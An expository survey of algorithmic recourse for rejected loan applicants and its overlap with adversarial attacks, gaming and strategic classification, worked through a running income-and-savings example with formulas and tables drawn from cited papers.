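# Adversarial recourse and the manipulation of classifiers by people acting on their explanations

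## What recourse is and who might exploit it

Algorithmic recourse is advice to a rejected person on which changes would reverse an automated decision. In the standard example, a bank decides on loans using a classifier, a program that takes an applicant's recorded features (income, savings, debts and so on) and returns either accept or reject. The bank then tells rejected applicants what they could change to be accepted. Researchers have also studied recourse in hiring, insurance, bail and public services. In each case, the applicant is the person being classified, and the decision-maker is the organisation that runs the classifier and gives the advice.

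The advice describes what the classifier will accept, which is not quite the same as what makes a good borrower, so an applicant can follow it and become no better able to repay. An honest applicant can also follow it exactly and be rejected again because a figure in the file was slightly off when the bank worked out what to recommend. These problems need different remedies. Researchers confusingly call advice that still works despite errors in the file "adversarially robust recourse", though there may be no adversary.

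### The recourse problem

Much of the field starts from a proposal by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They argued that a bank can help a rejected applicant without explaining the inner workings of its model. It only has to describe a nearby situation in which the answer would have been yes. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. A counterfactual explanation, in this sense, is the nearest altered set of features that the classifier would accept. To find one, the bank leaves its trained model f as it is and searches for the feature values x′ that minimise

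λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's actual features, y′ is the output the applicant wants, and d measures the distance between x and x′. The first term penalises outputs that differ from y′, and the search keeps raising the weight λ until the output for x′ is close enough to y′. To calculate d, Wachter and colleagues divide the size of each feature's change by how much that feature typically varies in the data, then add up the results. This distance favours answers that change only a few features, which are easier to explain.

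The search does not check whether the applicant could make the changes. Wachter and colleagues tried it on a model that predicts first-year grades at law school. When they restricted the race variable to its two valid values, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white. These counterfactuals are useful evidence of bias in the model, but students cannot act on them.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, moved from explanation to advice. Their search covers only actionable features, meaning those that the applicant is presumably able to change. Income qualifies and age does not. Some features move in one direction only: a person can gain a doctorate but cannot lose one. Write h(x) = 1 when the classifier accepts features x, and h(x) = 0 when it rejects them. The problem is then to

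minimise cost(a; x) subject to h(x + a) = 1 and a ∈ A(x)

where a is a list of changes, A(x) contains the changes open to this applicant, and the cost measures effort. A solution is the cheapest feasible change that flips the decision. If there is no solution, the bank has learned something else of importance, namely that its model offers this applicant no way in.

The cost function is a modelling choice, and Ustun and colleagues prefer to measure cost in percentiles of the population. Under their audit measure, a cost of 0.25 means that the applicant must move at least one feature by 25 percentiles or more. They audited a series of credit models built from the records of 30,000 people, varying a standard training setting that pushes a model to use fewer features. As they varied it, accuracy barely changed, but the median cost of recourse nearly doubled, from 0.20 to 0.39, and some people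 lost recourse altogether. The obstacle was a single feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan. Replacing "ever" with "recently" would restore those people's recourse. An applicant's prospects of recourse can therefore depend on technical choices that the bank makes for other reasons.

### How one change spreads to other features

The expression x + a treats each feature as if it could change without affecting the others, but real features often change together. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a home-buyer who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The classifier accepts when salary plus five times the bank balance reaches $225,000. If the features were independent, the home-buyer would need a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if home-buyers save 30 per cent of what they earn, a raise of $10,000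 also adds $3,000 to the balance, which is just enough for acceptance. The $25,000 raise recommended by treating the features as independent is two and a half times what the home-buyer needs.

To capture such effects, Karimi and colleagues use a structural causal model: a set of equations stating how each feature is produced by its causes and by unobserved background factors. A recourse action becomes an intervention in that model. It sets some features to new values and lets the consequences run on to whatever those features influence. Write CF(x, a) for the features the applicant ends up with after the consequences have arrived. The recourse problem now reads

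minimise cost(a; x) subject to h(CF(x, a)) = 1 and a ∈ F(x)

with F(x) for the set of feasible actions. Recourse is valid when it meets the first condition, that is, when the classifier accepts the applicant who has carried it out.

The causal effects of an action can hurt as well as help. A farming team that moves its rice paddy uphill for a better yield also gets colder air, by roughly one degree Celsius per 100 metres, which may cancel the gain. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing just the features listed in a counterfactual explanation will reproduce that counterfactual only if those features influence no others. The causal view also distinguishes two kinds of feature that the dial view treats alike. No action can change a person's race, while a credit score can change, but only through other features such as salary and savings, so "raise your credit score" is not a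 step anyone can take directly.

Karimi and colleagues compared their advice with advice from earlier methods for 50 rejected people in a German credit dataset. The earlier advice required on average 39 per cent more effort when the classifier was a logistic regression, and 65 per cent more when it was a decision tree. These figures depend on the causal model being correct. The team assumed which features influence which and fitted the equations to data, but Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues point out in *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) that observational data alone cannot establish the true causal model. This may be one reason why the great majority of the 50 or so methods they surveyed offered only counterfactual explanations.

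### An applicant with income 1 and savings 1

A smaller example shows where the trouble starts. An applicant has an income of 1 and savings of 1, in whatever units one likes. Savings follow income one for one:

savings = income + background factor

Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, use the same equation in their own example. The classifier accepts an applicant when income plus savings is at least 4, but the applicant's actual ability to repay depends only on income, which must be at least 2.

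Suppose the applicant raises her income by 1. Her savings currently equal her income, so her background factor is 0. The action sets her income to 2, and the equation then gives savings of 2 + 0 = 2. Her total is 4, the classifier accepts her, and she can repay.

Suppose instead she borrows 2 from a relative and shows it to the bank as savings. Her savings rise to 3, but her income stays at 1, because in the equation income affects savings and savings do not affect income. The total is again 4, so the classifier accepts her, but she cannot repay.

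| Action | Income | Savings | Total | Classifier | Able to repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | Rejects | No |
| Raise income by 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Accepts | Yes |
| Show 2 of borrowed savings | 1 | 3 | 4 | Accepts | No |

Both actions are valid recourse, because the recourse problem includes a cost, a list of feasible actions and the classifier's output, but not repayment. If every unit of change costs the same, the honest action has the lower cost, since it takes one unit rather than two. But if a unit of borrowed savings costs less than half as much as a unit of income, the lowest-cost valid action is the one that leaves the bank with a bad loan. That difference in cost is plausible, since the borrowed money has to sit in an account for only a few weeks.

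A method that ignores the causal link between the two features makes matters worse. It would calculate that income has to rise by 2, and so would overestimate the effort of honest improvement by a factor of two.

### Three threats

Borrowing to inflate savings is an instance of gaming, which means changing features so that the prediction improves but the true outcome does not. In improvement, the true outcome gets better too. As an example of gaming, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, describe a job applicant who smiles because the software that scores video interviews rewards smiling. Gaming need not involve a lie, or even bad intent. Karimi and colleagues mention borrowing from family as one ordinary way to act on a bank balance, and do not suggest that a lender might object. Advice that amounts to gaming can also come from people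 who are not trying to cheat. One list of changes that Ustun and colleagues generated for a 28-year-old borrower includes a payment 60 to 89 days late, though the borrower previously had none. This change helps to flip the prediction, but it is hard to see how it would make anyone a safer borrower.

Ustun and colleagues warn that a loan may harm the borrower as well as the bank if the borrower flips the prediction without becoming able to repay. They also observe that the risk has not stopped lawmakers or credit bureaus from telling consumers how to get credit. American law requires lenders to explain refusals, and the bureaus offer simulators that show which actions would change a credit score. A separate field, strategic classification, studies classifiers whose subjects change their features in response to the decision rule.

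Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2022) study a different threat, which arises from the features on which the bank bases its advice. Those features may contain a measurement error or a misreport, or may go out of date while the applicant follows the recommendation. If the applicant with income 1 in fact had savings of 0.9, a raise of 1 would take her to 3.9, and the classifier would reject her again. They define an uncertainty set containing all the feature values that an applicant might plausibly have, given what was reported, and call a recourse action adversarially robust if that single action is valid for every member of the set. They prove that, under mild conditions, the recommendation that requires the least effort is never adversarially robust.

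"Adversarial" here refers to the worst case. The mathematics is the same whether a lie, a typing error or a cut in working hours produced the discrepancy, so robust advice does nothing to stop gaming. If a bank adds a safety margin and asks for a total of 4.2, an applicant who would be rejected after borrowing 2 can borrow 2.2 and be accepted.

The model's developer could also exploit recourse. In an earlier version of their paper, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe a result by Slack and colleagues, who showed that a malicious developer can train a classifier so that tiny changes to a person's features drastically alter how much that person must do to reverse a decision. The attack works against recourse methods that search by following the slope of the model's output. Anyone who knew the right tiny change could then get a much easier path to a favorable decision than an applicant who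 did not. Tampering with the training data might have a similar effect. In either case, the applicant has done nothing wrong, and checking the applicant's file would not reveal the problem.

The 2022 paper has a narrower focus than an alternative early version, *On the Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, in which Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf required advice to withstand small changes in the person, an updated classifier and revised causal assumptions. The version that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021 covered only changes in the person and only linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the sum with a threshold. The full paper, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning the next year, extended the method to neural networks and tested it on five datasets.

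### Recourse as a promise

Several authors think a bank should not be free to simply replace its advice, which makes errors in the file matter more. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue from planning. People pursue distant goals in steps, such as taking a course to earn a certificate, using the certificate to get a second job, and saving money from that job. Someone refused a car loan can lose the job they needed the car for. People can plan around a refusal only if they know what would reverse it and can rely on that answer still holding once they have done their part. This matters most for people with little money to spare. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano cite a survey in which only 41 per cent of American adults could have met an unexpected $500 expense from their existing finances.

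Wachter and colleagues had already suggested that a decision-maker could give such assurance by contract, agreeing to grant the loan if the applicant met the stated terms within a set period. They offered this as an option, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite them, among others, for the stronger view that the decision-maker must commit itself for recourse to be trustworthy.

Such a commitment can leave the bank with no good option if the applicant's circumstances change. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues imagine a bank that promises a loan if the applicant increases their savings by a given amount. The applicant saves the money but loses some working hours, and the classifier still predicts default. If the bank refuses the loan, it wastes the applicant's effort and loses trust. If it lends anyway, it may lose its money, and the applicant may go bankrupt and be unable to get future loans.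 They conclude that the bank should allow for such changes before it gives the advice. This seems broadly right, though it means asking more of applicants from the start.

A promise that the bank keeps even if the classifier later rejects the applicant also rewards lying. Suppose a man's true income and savings are both 0.5, but he reports 1 and 1. The bank recommends a raise of 1 and promises him a loan if he gets it. He gets the raise, which brings his income and savings to 1.5 each. With a total of 3, he cannot repay. The classifier correctly rejects him, but the bank lends to him anyway because it promised to. Had he told the truth, the bank would have asked for a raise of 1.5, which would have brought his income to 2 and made him a sound borrower. Unlike the applicant with the borrowed savings, who deceived the classifier at the point of decision, he lied earlier, when the bank set the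 terms.

The bank could protect itself in this instance by promising a loan at an income of 2, rather than in return for a raise of 1. That wording does not help if the applicant misstates a figure that the advice does not ask them to change. Someone with an income of 1 and no savings, who claims savings of 1, would reach an income of 2 and savings of only 1. They would again fall short of the threshold, but the bank would still be bound by its promise. A bank that intends to honour its advice therefore has to verify the applicant's figures when it gives the advice, as well as when the applicant returns to collect the loan.

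## Why recourse and adversarial attacks use the same search

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, shows a handwritten 0 that a classifier reads as a 5 because of a few dots scattered around it. Anyone who wants to build such an input looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. A bank that wants to advise a rejected applicant looks for the smallest change too. With x for the present features and x′ for the altered ones, the two problems are:

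- Recourse: minimise d(x, x′) subject to h(x′) = 1
- Attack: minimise d(x, x′) subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x)

A rejected applicant has h(x) = 0, and the classifier has only two answers, so the condition for recourse (an acceptance) is the same as the condition for an attack (a changed answer). Neither problem has a term for whether the new answer is correct. Wachter and colleagues noticed the resemblance early and called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". Researchers still disagree about whether counterfactuals and adversarial examples are the same thing. The question matters to a bank because the recourse instructions it gives applicants might also be instructions for deceiving its model.

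### The answer for a linear score

The overlap is easiest to see when the classifier computes a linear score f(x) = w·x + b and accepts when the score is at least 0. In the running example the score is income + savings − 4, so both weights in w are 1, and the applicant with income 1 and savings 1 scores −2. Write s for the score the bank wants her to reach, m = s − f(x) for the gap, and δ for the change in her features. With squared Euclidean distance, Wachter's objective becomes

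(w·δ − m)² + λ‖δ‖²

The weight λ now multiplies the distance instead of the error, so a small λ here does the work of a large λ in the original version. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(w·δ − m)w + λδ = 0

This forces δ to be a multiple of w, which means that each feature changes in proportion to its weight. Substituting δ = kw gives k(λ + ‖w‖²) = m, and therefore

δ = m w / (λ + ‖w‖²)

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, 2 in the example. For any positive λ the recommended change stops short of the target. With λ = 2 the applicant would add 0.5 to her income and 0.5 to her savings, reach a total of 3, and receive another rejection. With λ = 0.1 she would reach about 3.9. As λ goes to zero, the change becomes m w / ‖w‖², which is +1 income and +1 savings, and her total is exactly 4.

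That limit is also the minimal attack. DeepFool, a standard attack algorithm by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, moves an input by −f(x) w / ‖w‖², the shortest step to the boundary of a linear classifier. For a curved boundary, it repeats the step. When the bank's target is the acceptance threshold, s = 0 and m = −f(x), so the recourse formula is identical to DeepFool's.

A 2021 preprint by Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues printed the recourse formula with an extra λ in the numerator, an error they corrected in the version published the next year. *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations* (Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024) still contains the error. With the extra λ, the recommended change shrinks to zero as λ does, so a bank that cared only about reaching the target would advise the applicant to do nothing. At λ = 2, the wrong formula gives changes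 of +1 and +1 and an objective of 4, while the correct changes of +0.5 and +0.5 lower it to 2. The 2024 paper uses the wrong formula to bound how much recourse costs differ between two kinds of linear model, so that bound should be derived again before anyone relies on it.

The applicant could reach an income of 2 and savings of 2 by honestly raising each by 1, after which she could repay the loan. She could also forge a payslip that adds 1 to her income and borrow 1 from a relative to show as savings. The bank's file would contain the same two numbers, but she would still earn 1 and could not repay. The same search result therefore serves for both improvement and deception.

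### How close the outputs are in practice

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared recourse methods with attacks, first in theory and then on data. Alongside DeepFool they studied an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which minimises the distance plus a penalty, weighted by a constant c, for failing to change the answer. For a linear score this attack changes the features by c·w. The Euclidean distance between its output and that of Wachter's search is

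|m / (λ + ‖w‖²) − c| · ‖w‖

which vanishes when λ goes to zero and c equals m / ‖w‖². In the running example that value of c is 1. For DeepFool, the distance that remains as λ goes to zero is |s| / ‖w‖, which depends only on the bank's target and the weights. A bank that asks for a total of 4.2 as a safety margin therefore recommends a point about 0.14 away from the attack's.

The theorems' upper bounds on these distances can be very loose. With λ = 0.1 and c = 1, the two outputs in the running example are 0.07 apart, while the bound is about 27. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that no pair of outputs exceeded the bounds on their datasets, but a bound this loose is hard to exceed, so their direct measurements are better evidence.

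Pawelczyk and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each of three datasets: 48,842 census records, about 10,000 records of criminal defendants and 1,000 credit applications. They also added a second pair of methods, the recourse method C-CHVAE and the natural adversarial examples of Zhao and colleagues. Both search through a generative model, which has learned what realistic records look like, so their outputs resemble real data. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that these two methods solve the same problem if they share a generative model and the recourse method may change every feature. The table gives the range of average rank correlations across the datasets and classifiers. A value of 1 means the two outputs rank the features in the same order of change, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

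| Recourse method | Carlini–Wagner attack | DeepFool attack | Natural adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's search | 0.88–0.98 | 0.91–0.97 | 0.44–0.83 |
| C-CHVAE | 0.52–0.86 | 0.57–0.80 | 0.90–1.00 |

The type of search evidently matters more than its purpose. Wachter's search resembles the two attacks that follow the slope of the score, and C-CHVAE resembles the attack that uses a generative model. An auditor who saw only the changes would have trouble telling whether they came from a recourse method or an attack.

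The experiments somewhat favour agreement between recourse methods and attacks. To make the comparison fair, Pawelczyk and colleagues let the recourse methods change every feature, including age and gender, which real advice would not ask people to change. They also gave C-CHVAE and the attack they compared it with the same generative model. As they point out, a bank can fix some features and run the same mathematics on the rest, but an attacker may then be able to change features that the advice leaves out. The measured overlap is therefore probably an upper estimate for lending.

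### Whether an adversarial example has to be wrong

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent but argue that they differ in meaning, because a person can make sense of a change in salary but not of a change in thousands of pixel values. *Countering Overfitting with Counterfactual Examples*, a 2025 paper that uses counterfactuals to make models generalise better, distinguishes them by purpose, since people build adversarial examples to harm a model and counterfactuals to understand it.

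Freiesleben argues that neither the type of data nor the intention can define the difference between counterfactuals and adversarial examples. Attackers now work on loan data, where every feature has a meaning, and an applicant may ask for a counterfactual in order to cheat. Freiesleben instead imagines a classifier that is always right. It would still have counterfactuals, since for any image of a 3 there is some nearest image that it labels 9, but it would have no adversarial examples, because nothing could fool it. The two therefore cannot be the same. A counterfactual is the nearest input that gets a different answer, whether right or wrong. An adversarial example is any input within a chosen distance that gets a different, wrong answer.

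The definitions also differ on distance, though Freiesleben considers this less important. An attack works just as well if it changes the input slightly more than necessary, but an explanation that does so can mislead. Suppose a bank rejects a woman's application, and the nearest accepted alternative changes only her finances, while a slightly more distant one also changes her gender. If the bank shows her the more distant one, she will conclude that her gender counted against her, even if the model ignores gender.

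This account also helps explain why the same search tends to yield sensible advice from loan data and nonsense from images. Real images fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, so the nearest point with a different label is usually unlike the model's training data, and the model is often wrong there. Tables have fewer features and simpler relations between them. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, confirm that the standard methods tend to produce adversarial examples when applied to images. To avoid this, they run the attack on a compressed representation of the image, which keeps the result close to real images.

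In the running example, an income of 2 with savings of 2 is a counterfactual under Freiesleben's definitions because it is the nearest accepted point. It is not an adversarial example, since someone with those finances can repay. An income of 1 with savings of 3, reached by borrowing from a relative, is an adversarial example because the classifier wrongly accepts it, but it is too far away to be a counterfactual. An adversarial example can also be very close to the counterfactual, such as an income of 1.99 with savings of 2.01, which is wrongly accepted because repayment requires an income of 2. A bank could not tell from the search that this acceptance is wrong, because it would need to know who repays.

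It is harder to say whether the forged payslip is an adversarial example. The file shows an income of 2 and savings of 2, and anyone who really has them should be accepted. Freiesleben attaches the correct label to the feature values, so by this definition the classifier has made no mistake and there is no adversarial example. But the bank has lent to someone who earns 1. Even the perfect classifier in the thought experiment would have approved the loan, because it receives only the reported figures. A better model would detect the borrowed savings, but the bank could detect the forged payslip only by checking the documents.

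Some recent work no longer requires an adversarial example to be misclassified. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) describes a training method in which the search for a counterfactual also supplies adversarial examples with almost no extra computation. It counts a partly completed counterfactual as adversarial if the change so far is small enough, following the older view that an attack is a change too slight to notice. This is reasonable for pixels, but for a loan applicant just below the income she needs, a small raise may make the difference between defaulting and repaying, so the changed prediction may be correct.

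### The case for a common core

*The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vorobeychik, 2023) argues that researchers exaggerate most of these distinctions. The basic attack problem is to bring the model's output as close as possible to a chosen target while keeping the cost of the change below a limit. Swapping the goal and the constraint gives the recourse problem, which is to find the lowest-cost change that brings the output close enough to the target. Strategic classification also has this form.

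Two common objections to treating recourse and adversarial attacks as the same search are that recourse must be actionable and that it should change only a few features. Vorobeychik replies that attackers face the same demands. Someone disguising a malicious program must leave it able to do its damage, and many papers study attacks that alter just a few features. On this view, the cost function is the main difference between fields, and it often differs only because of habit or mathematical convenience. Vorobeychik acknowledges some real differences. For instance, if a college has a fixed number of places, whether an applicant's changes succeed depends on what the other applicants do, which the basic attack problem does not account for.

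The replies to both objections are convincing, but they don't refute Freiesleben's point about the true label. The usual formula for training a model to resist attacks keeps each example's original label when its features change. This is correct for malicious software, because disguising a virus doesn't make it harmless. But an applicant who has earned a raise may now be able to repay, in which case the original label is wrong and the model would be trained to reject them.

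*Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) applies the search that recourse and adversarial attacks share. Its procedure lists every set of feature values that a person could reach through a given set of actions, then checks whether the model accepts any of them. In lending, if the model accepts none, a rejected applicant has no way to get approved through those actions. In content moderation, if the model accepts any, a malicious user could get past the filter. The computation is the same in both cases, and the meaning of the result depends on which actions the auditor lists. A lender could reasonably run the test twice, once with steps such as earning more and once with steps such as borrowing savings for a month. In the running example, both tests would find feature values that the model accepts, which means that the applicant has a legitimate route to approval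 but could also manipulate the model.

Researchers are also starting to use attack methods to generate explanations. Attacks on models of networks look for the added connections that most affect a prediction, and *ATEX-CF* (2026) uses these techniques to explain predictions.

### Measuring effort in money

Recourse and adversarial attacks may differ mainly in their cost functions, and distance is a poor cost function for an attacker on loan or fraud data. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, give the example of a fraudster whose transaction has two recorded features, an amount of $200 and an Android phone. Researchers who attack images usually require the change to be imperceptible, but it is unclear what that would mean for a switch from Android to iPhone. The fraudster has no reason to care about imperceptibility,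 only about what the switch costs and what the fraud brings in.

Kireev and colleagues therefore replace distance with a cost c(x, x′), which can be measured in dollars and can differ between raising a feature and lowering it. In one version of their model the attacker has a fixed budget, and in the other the attacker goes ahead only if the gain minus the cost reaches a minimum profit. Their algorithm changes one feature at a time, choosing the change that moves the score furthest per unit of cost.

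In the running example, an income of 2 with savings of 2 is a Euclidean distance of 1.41 from the applicant's starting point, and an income of 1 with savings of 3 is 2 away, so the algorithm chooses the first, honest-looking point. If borrowed savings cost a tenth as much as income, the algorithm changes only savings. The search is the same for an applicant who means to earn the change and one who means to fake it, but their costs differ, and the bank does not know which costs apply.

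Kireev and colleagues tested their attacks on data about automated Twitter accounts, about 600,000 payments and 300,000 home-loan applicants. Against undefended fraud detectors, the average successful attack made a profit of about $10 to $125, depending on the model. Their algorithm also succeeded more often, and at lower cost, than a method adapted from image attacks. The dollar figures depend on the team's own price estimates. The attacks also treat features as independent, a simplification that Karimi and colleagues criticised in recourse. The team counts any affordable change that wins acceptance as an attack, even if the change is real. This definition suits fraud detection better than lending, where it would count an applicant who won approval by paying off a debt as an attacker.

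The choice of cost also affects defences. When the team trained the home-loan model to withstand attackers with a fixed budget, the training gave little protection against attackers who pursued profit, and in some settings their profits rose. Training worked better when it assumed a larger budget where the attacker had more to gain. The team also tried blanking out every feature that an attacker could change, which was 28 of the 33 in the home-loan data. Accuracy fell from 68 per cent to about 56 per cent, where guessing would have scored 50. A lender that did this would lose most of its ability to predict repayment and nearly everything it could advise a rejected applicant to change.

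## When following a recommendation deceives the classifier

A lender that wants to stop gaming without blocking honest improvement has to tell the two apart, and the application file may not show the difference. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish them by their effect on the true outcome, Y, which the decision-maker wants to predict. For a loan, Y is 1 if the applicant can repay and 0 if she cannot. Gaming and improvement both lead to a better prediction, but only improvement raises Y.

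Applying this definition means answering a counterfactual question: what would Y have been for this same person if she had changed her features in this way? Write Δ(x) for the features of someone who starts at x and then responds to the classifier h. Her improvement is

I(h; x) = E[Y after moving to Δ(x)] − E[Y at x]

where E stands for the expected value. In the running example, the raise takes Y from 0 to 1, so the improvement is 1. Borrowed savings leave Y at 0. Miller and colleagues also average the improvement over the whole population, and say that a classifier incentivises improvement if the average is above zero and gaming if it is not. The average can be too generous. If nine out of ten rejected applicants borrow savings and the tenth earns a raise, the average improvement is 0.1 and the classifier passes, although nine of the ten new loans go to people who cannot repay them.

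Changing a feature can raise Y only if that feature influences Y. Miller and colleagues imagine a software company that scores job candidates partly on their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, contributions are a cause variable, a feature that influences the true outcome, and a candidate who contributes more improves. If good engineers just tend to contribute more, contributions are an effect variable, a feature that the true outcome influences, and extra ones improve only the CV. Savings in the running example are neither, since income drives both savings and repayment, but padding them also does nothing to improve repayment. Common sense is not a reliable guide to these relationships. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding staff for punctuality does not raise productivity, even though it sounds as if it would.

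People can game a classifier in this sense without breaking any rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits children partly by the number of books in their homes, because that number predicts success at school. Parents who learn of this can fill an attic with books that nobody will read.

### The strategic classification game

Hardt and colleagues turned this situation into a game between a decision-maker and the people it classifies. In its simplest form, both sides know what each change of features costs, and play goes as follows:

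1. The decision-maker publishes a classifier h.
2. Each applicant looks at h and moves from her features x to new features x′, or stays where she is. Moving costs her c(x, x′).
3. The classifier decides on the new features.

An acceptance counts as +1 for the applicant and a rejection as −1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance is worth 2. A rejected applicant therefore finds the lowest-cost change to her features that would make h accept her, and makes it if the cost is below 2. If h already accepts her, she changes nothing. The decision-maker wants its decisions to match the truth about each applicant's original features. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds. The decision-maker has to work out how people will respond to each possible classifier before it chooses one.

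In the running example, suppose that padding savings costs 0.1 a unit and raising income costs 1 a unit. Suppose also that everyone's savings start out equal to their income and that nobody can borrow more than 2. If the acceptance threshold is a total of 4, the applicant with income 1 and savings 1 can qualify honestly by raising her income at a cost of 1, or she can pad her savings at a cost of 0.2. She and everyone else with an income between 1 and 2 will pad their savings, and none of them can repay.

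A bank that expects 2 units of padding can raise the threshold to 6. This works if padding is the only change that people have time to make. Someone with an income of 1.9 can reach a total of only 5.8, while someone with an income of 2 and savings of 2 can reach 6. But the second person was already a sound borrower, and now she too has to borrow 2 from a relative, because the classifier would reject her true figures.

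The decision-maker in this game scores itself against people's original features, so accepting an applicant who has become qualified still counts as a mistake. Suppose applicants do have time to earn a raise. At a threshold of 6, the applicant with income 1 and savings 1 can raise her income by 1 and pad by 2, for a total cost of 1.2. That is less than 2, so she does it, and she can now repay. A real bank would want to lend to her, but in the game the bank should have rejected her, and the threshold that makes the fewest errors is about 9.6. At that threshold, someone who was already creditworthy with an income of 2 has to raise it to 3.8 and pad as well. Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata (2025), in *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning*, likewise object that the classical models treat every response as gaming.

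The assumption suits spam better, because a spammer who rewrites a message is still a spammer. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on fake reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They based the cost of each change on the revenue a spammer would lose by making it. For example, removing a link to malicious software is expensive because the link is the purpose of the message. Their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers gamed it only a little and the assumed costs were only roughly right.

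Finding the best classifier is also hard. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for "separable" costs, where the cost of a move is the price of the new position minus the value of the old one, or zero if that is negative. Going from 50 books to 100, for example, costs the price of 50 books. For general costs, they prove that even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, which means that computer scientists do not expect any fast method to exist. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore also considers the weaker goal of a locally optimal classifier. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that separable costs are unrealistic because they make moving between any two sets of features free in at least one direction. This is a fair criticism for lending, where going from an income of 2 and savings of 1 to an income of 1 and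 savings of 2 requires borrowing, and going back requires a raise, so neither move is free.

### What honest people pay

The sound borrower who has to pad her savings bears a cost that the bank's accuracy figures leave out. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure it. A person's individual burden is the lowest cost at which she could get the classifier to accept her:

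b(x) = min c(x, x′) subject to h(x′) = 1

The social burden is the average of b(x) over everyone who is truly qualified. Suppose three qualified people have incomes of 2, 2.5 and 3, and each has savings equal to their income. At a threshold of 4, none of them has to do anything. At a threshold of 6, they have to pad by 2, 1 and 0, so their values of b(x) are 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the social burden rises from 0 to 0.1.

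Milli and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of costs, a decision-maker cannot avoid this. They first show that any classifier in their model is equivalent to one that accepts people whose probability of being qualified, given their features, is at least some threshold τ. The best τ is 0.5 if nobody games, but if people do, accuracy rises as τ increases from 0.5 to some τ* and then falls. The social burden, which is the cost to qualified people of reaching the threshold, never falls as τ rises. Any gain in accuracy over the 0.5 rule therefore adds to this burden, and τ*, the solution that Hardt and colleagues look for, imposes the heaviest burden that a sensible decision-maker would. Milli and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold between 0.5 and τ*. After a natural disaster, for example, people who need aid may find it very hard to change their features, but an aid organisation that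 ignores gaming will waste scarce supplies.

The proof assumes that a change costs something only if it makes the person more likely to be qualified, and that bigger gains cost more. Padding savings violates this assumption because it costs 0.1 a unit and doesn't make repayment more likely. In the running example, the bank can avoid the trade-off by ignoring savings and accepting anyone with an income of at least 2. Every qualified person is then accepted at no cost, padding achieves nothing, and the applicant with an income of 1 has to actually raise her income. Real lenders can rarely ignore the features that people can fake without losing accuracy, because those features often carry information that the others lack, as they did in Kireev and colleagues' home-loan data.

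The burden falls more heavily on some groups than on others. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that, among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. A lender that raises its threshold to guard against gaming therefore asks more of creditworthy Black applicants on average, and the gap widens as the threshold rises. A gap can also arise between groups with identical features if changing those features costs one group more. For example, a sound borrower with an income of 2 and no relative to borrow from has to raise her income by 1 to reach a total of 6, which costs her 1 instead of 0.2. Milli and colleagues used real credit scores but assumed the cost of gaining a point, so their study is better evidence that a gap exists than of its size.

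In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), Braverman and Garg count only what people actually spend. If the borrower without a relative decides that a loan is not worth a cost of 1, she gives up and spends nothing. Her cost is then zero by their measure and 1 by that of Milli and colleagues. The second figure seems closer to the harm, since she deserved the loan and did not get it.

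### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

A bank could look for a classifier to which the best response is honest improvement, instead of raising the bar for everyone. Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who can reliably design such classifiers must also be able to work out which features cause which. Their proof assumes a designer who, given any dataset and how hard each feature is to change, can either produce a classifier that incentivises improvement or correctly report that none exists. Say we know that two variables, such as savings and repayment, are directly linked, but not which causes the other. We treat repayment as the outcome, specify that people can change only their savings, and ask the designer for a classifier. If savings influence repayment, some change in savings will raise it, so the designer will find a classifier that rewards that change. If repayment influences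 savings, no change in savings will raise repayment, and the designer will report that no such classifier exists. Repeating this for each linked pair reveals the direction of cause and effect throughout the network.

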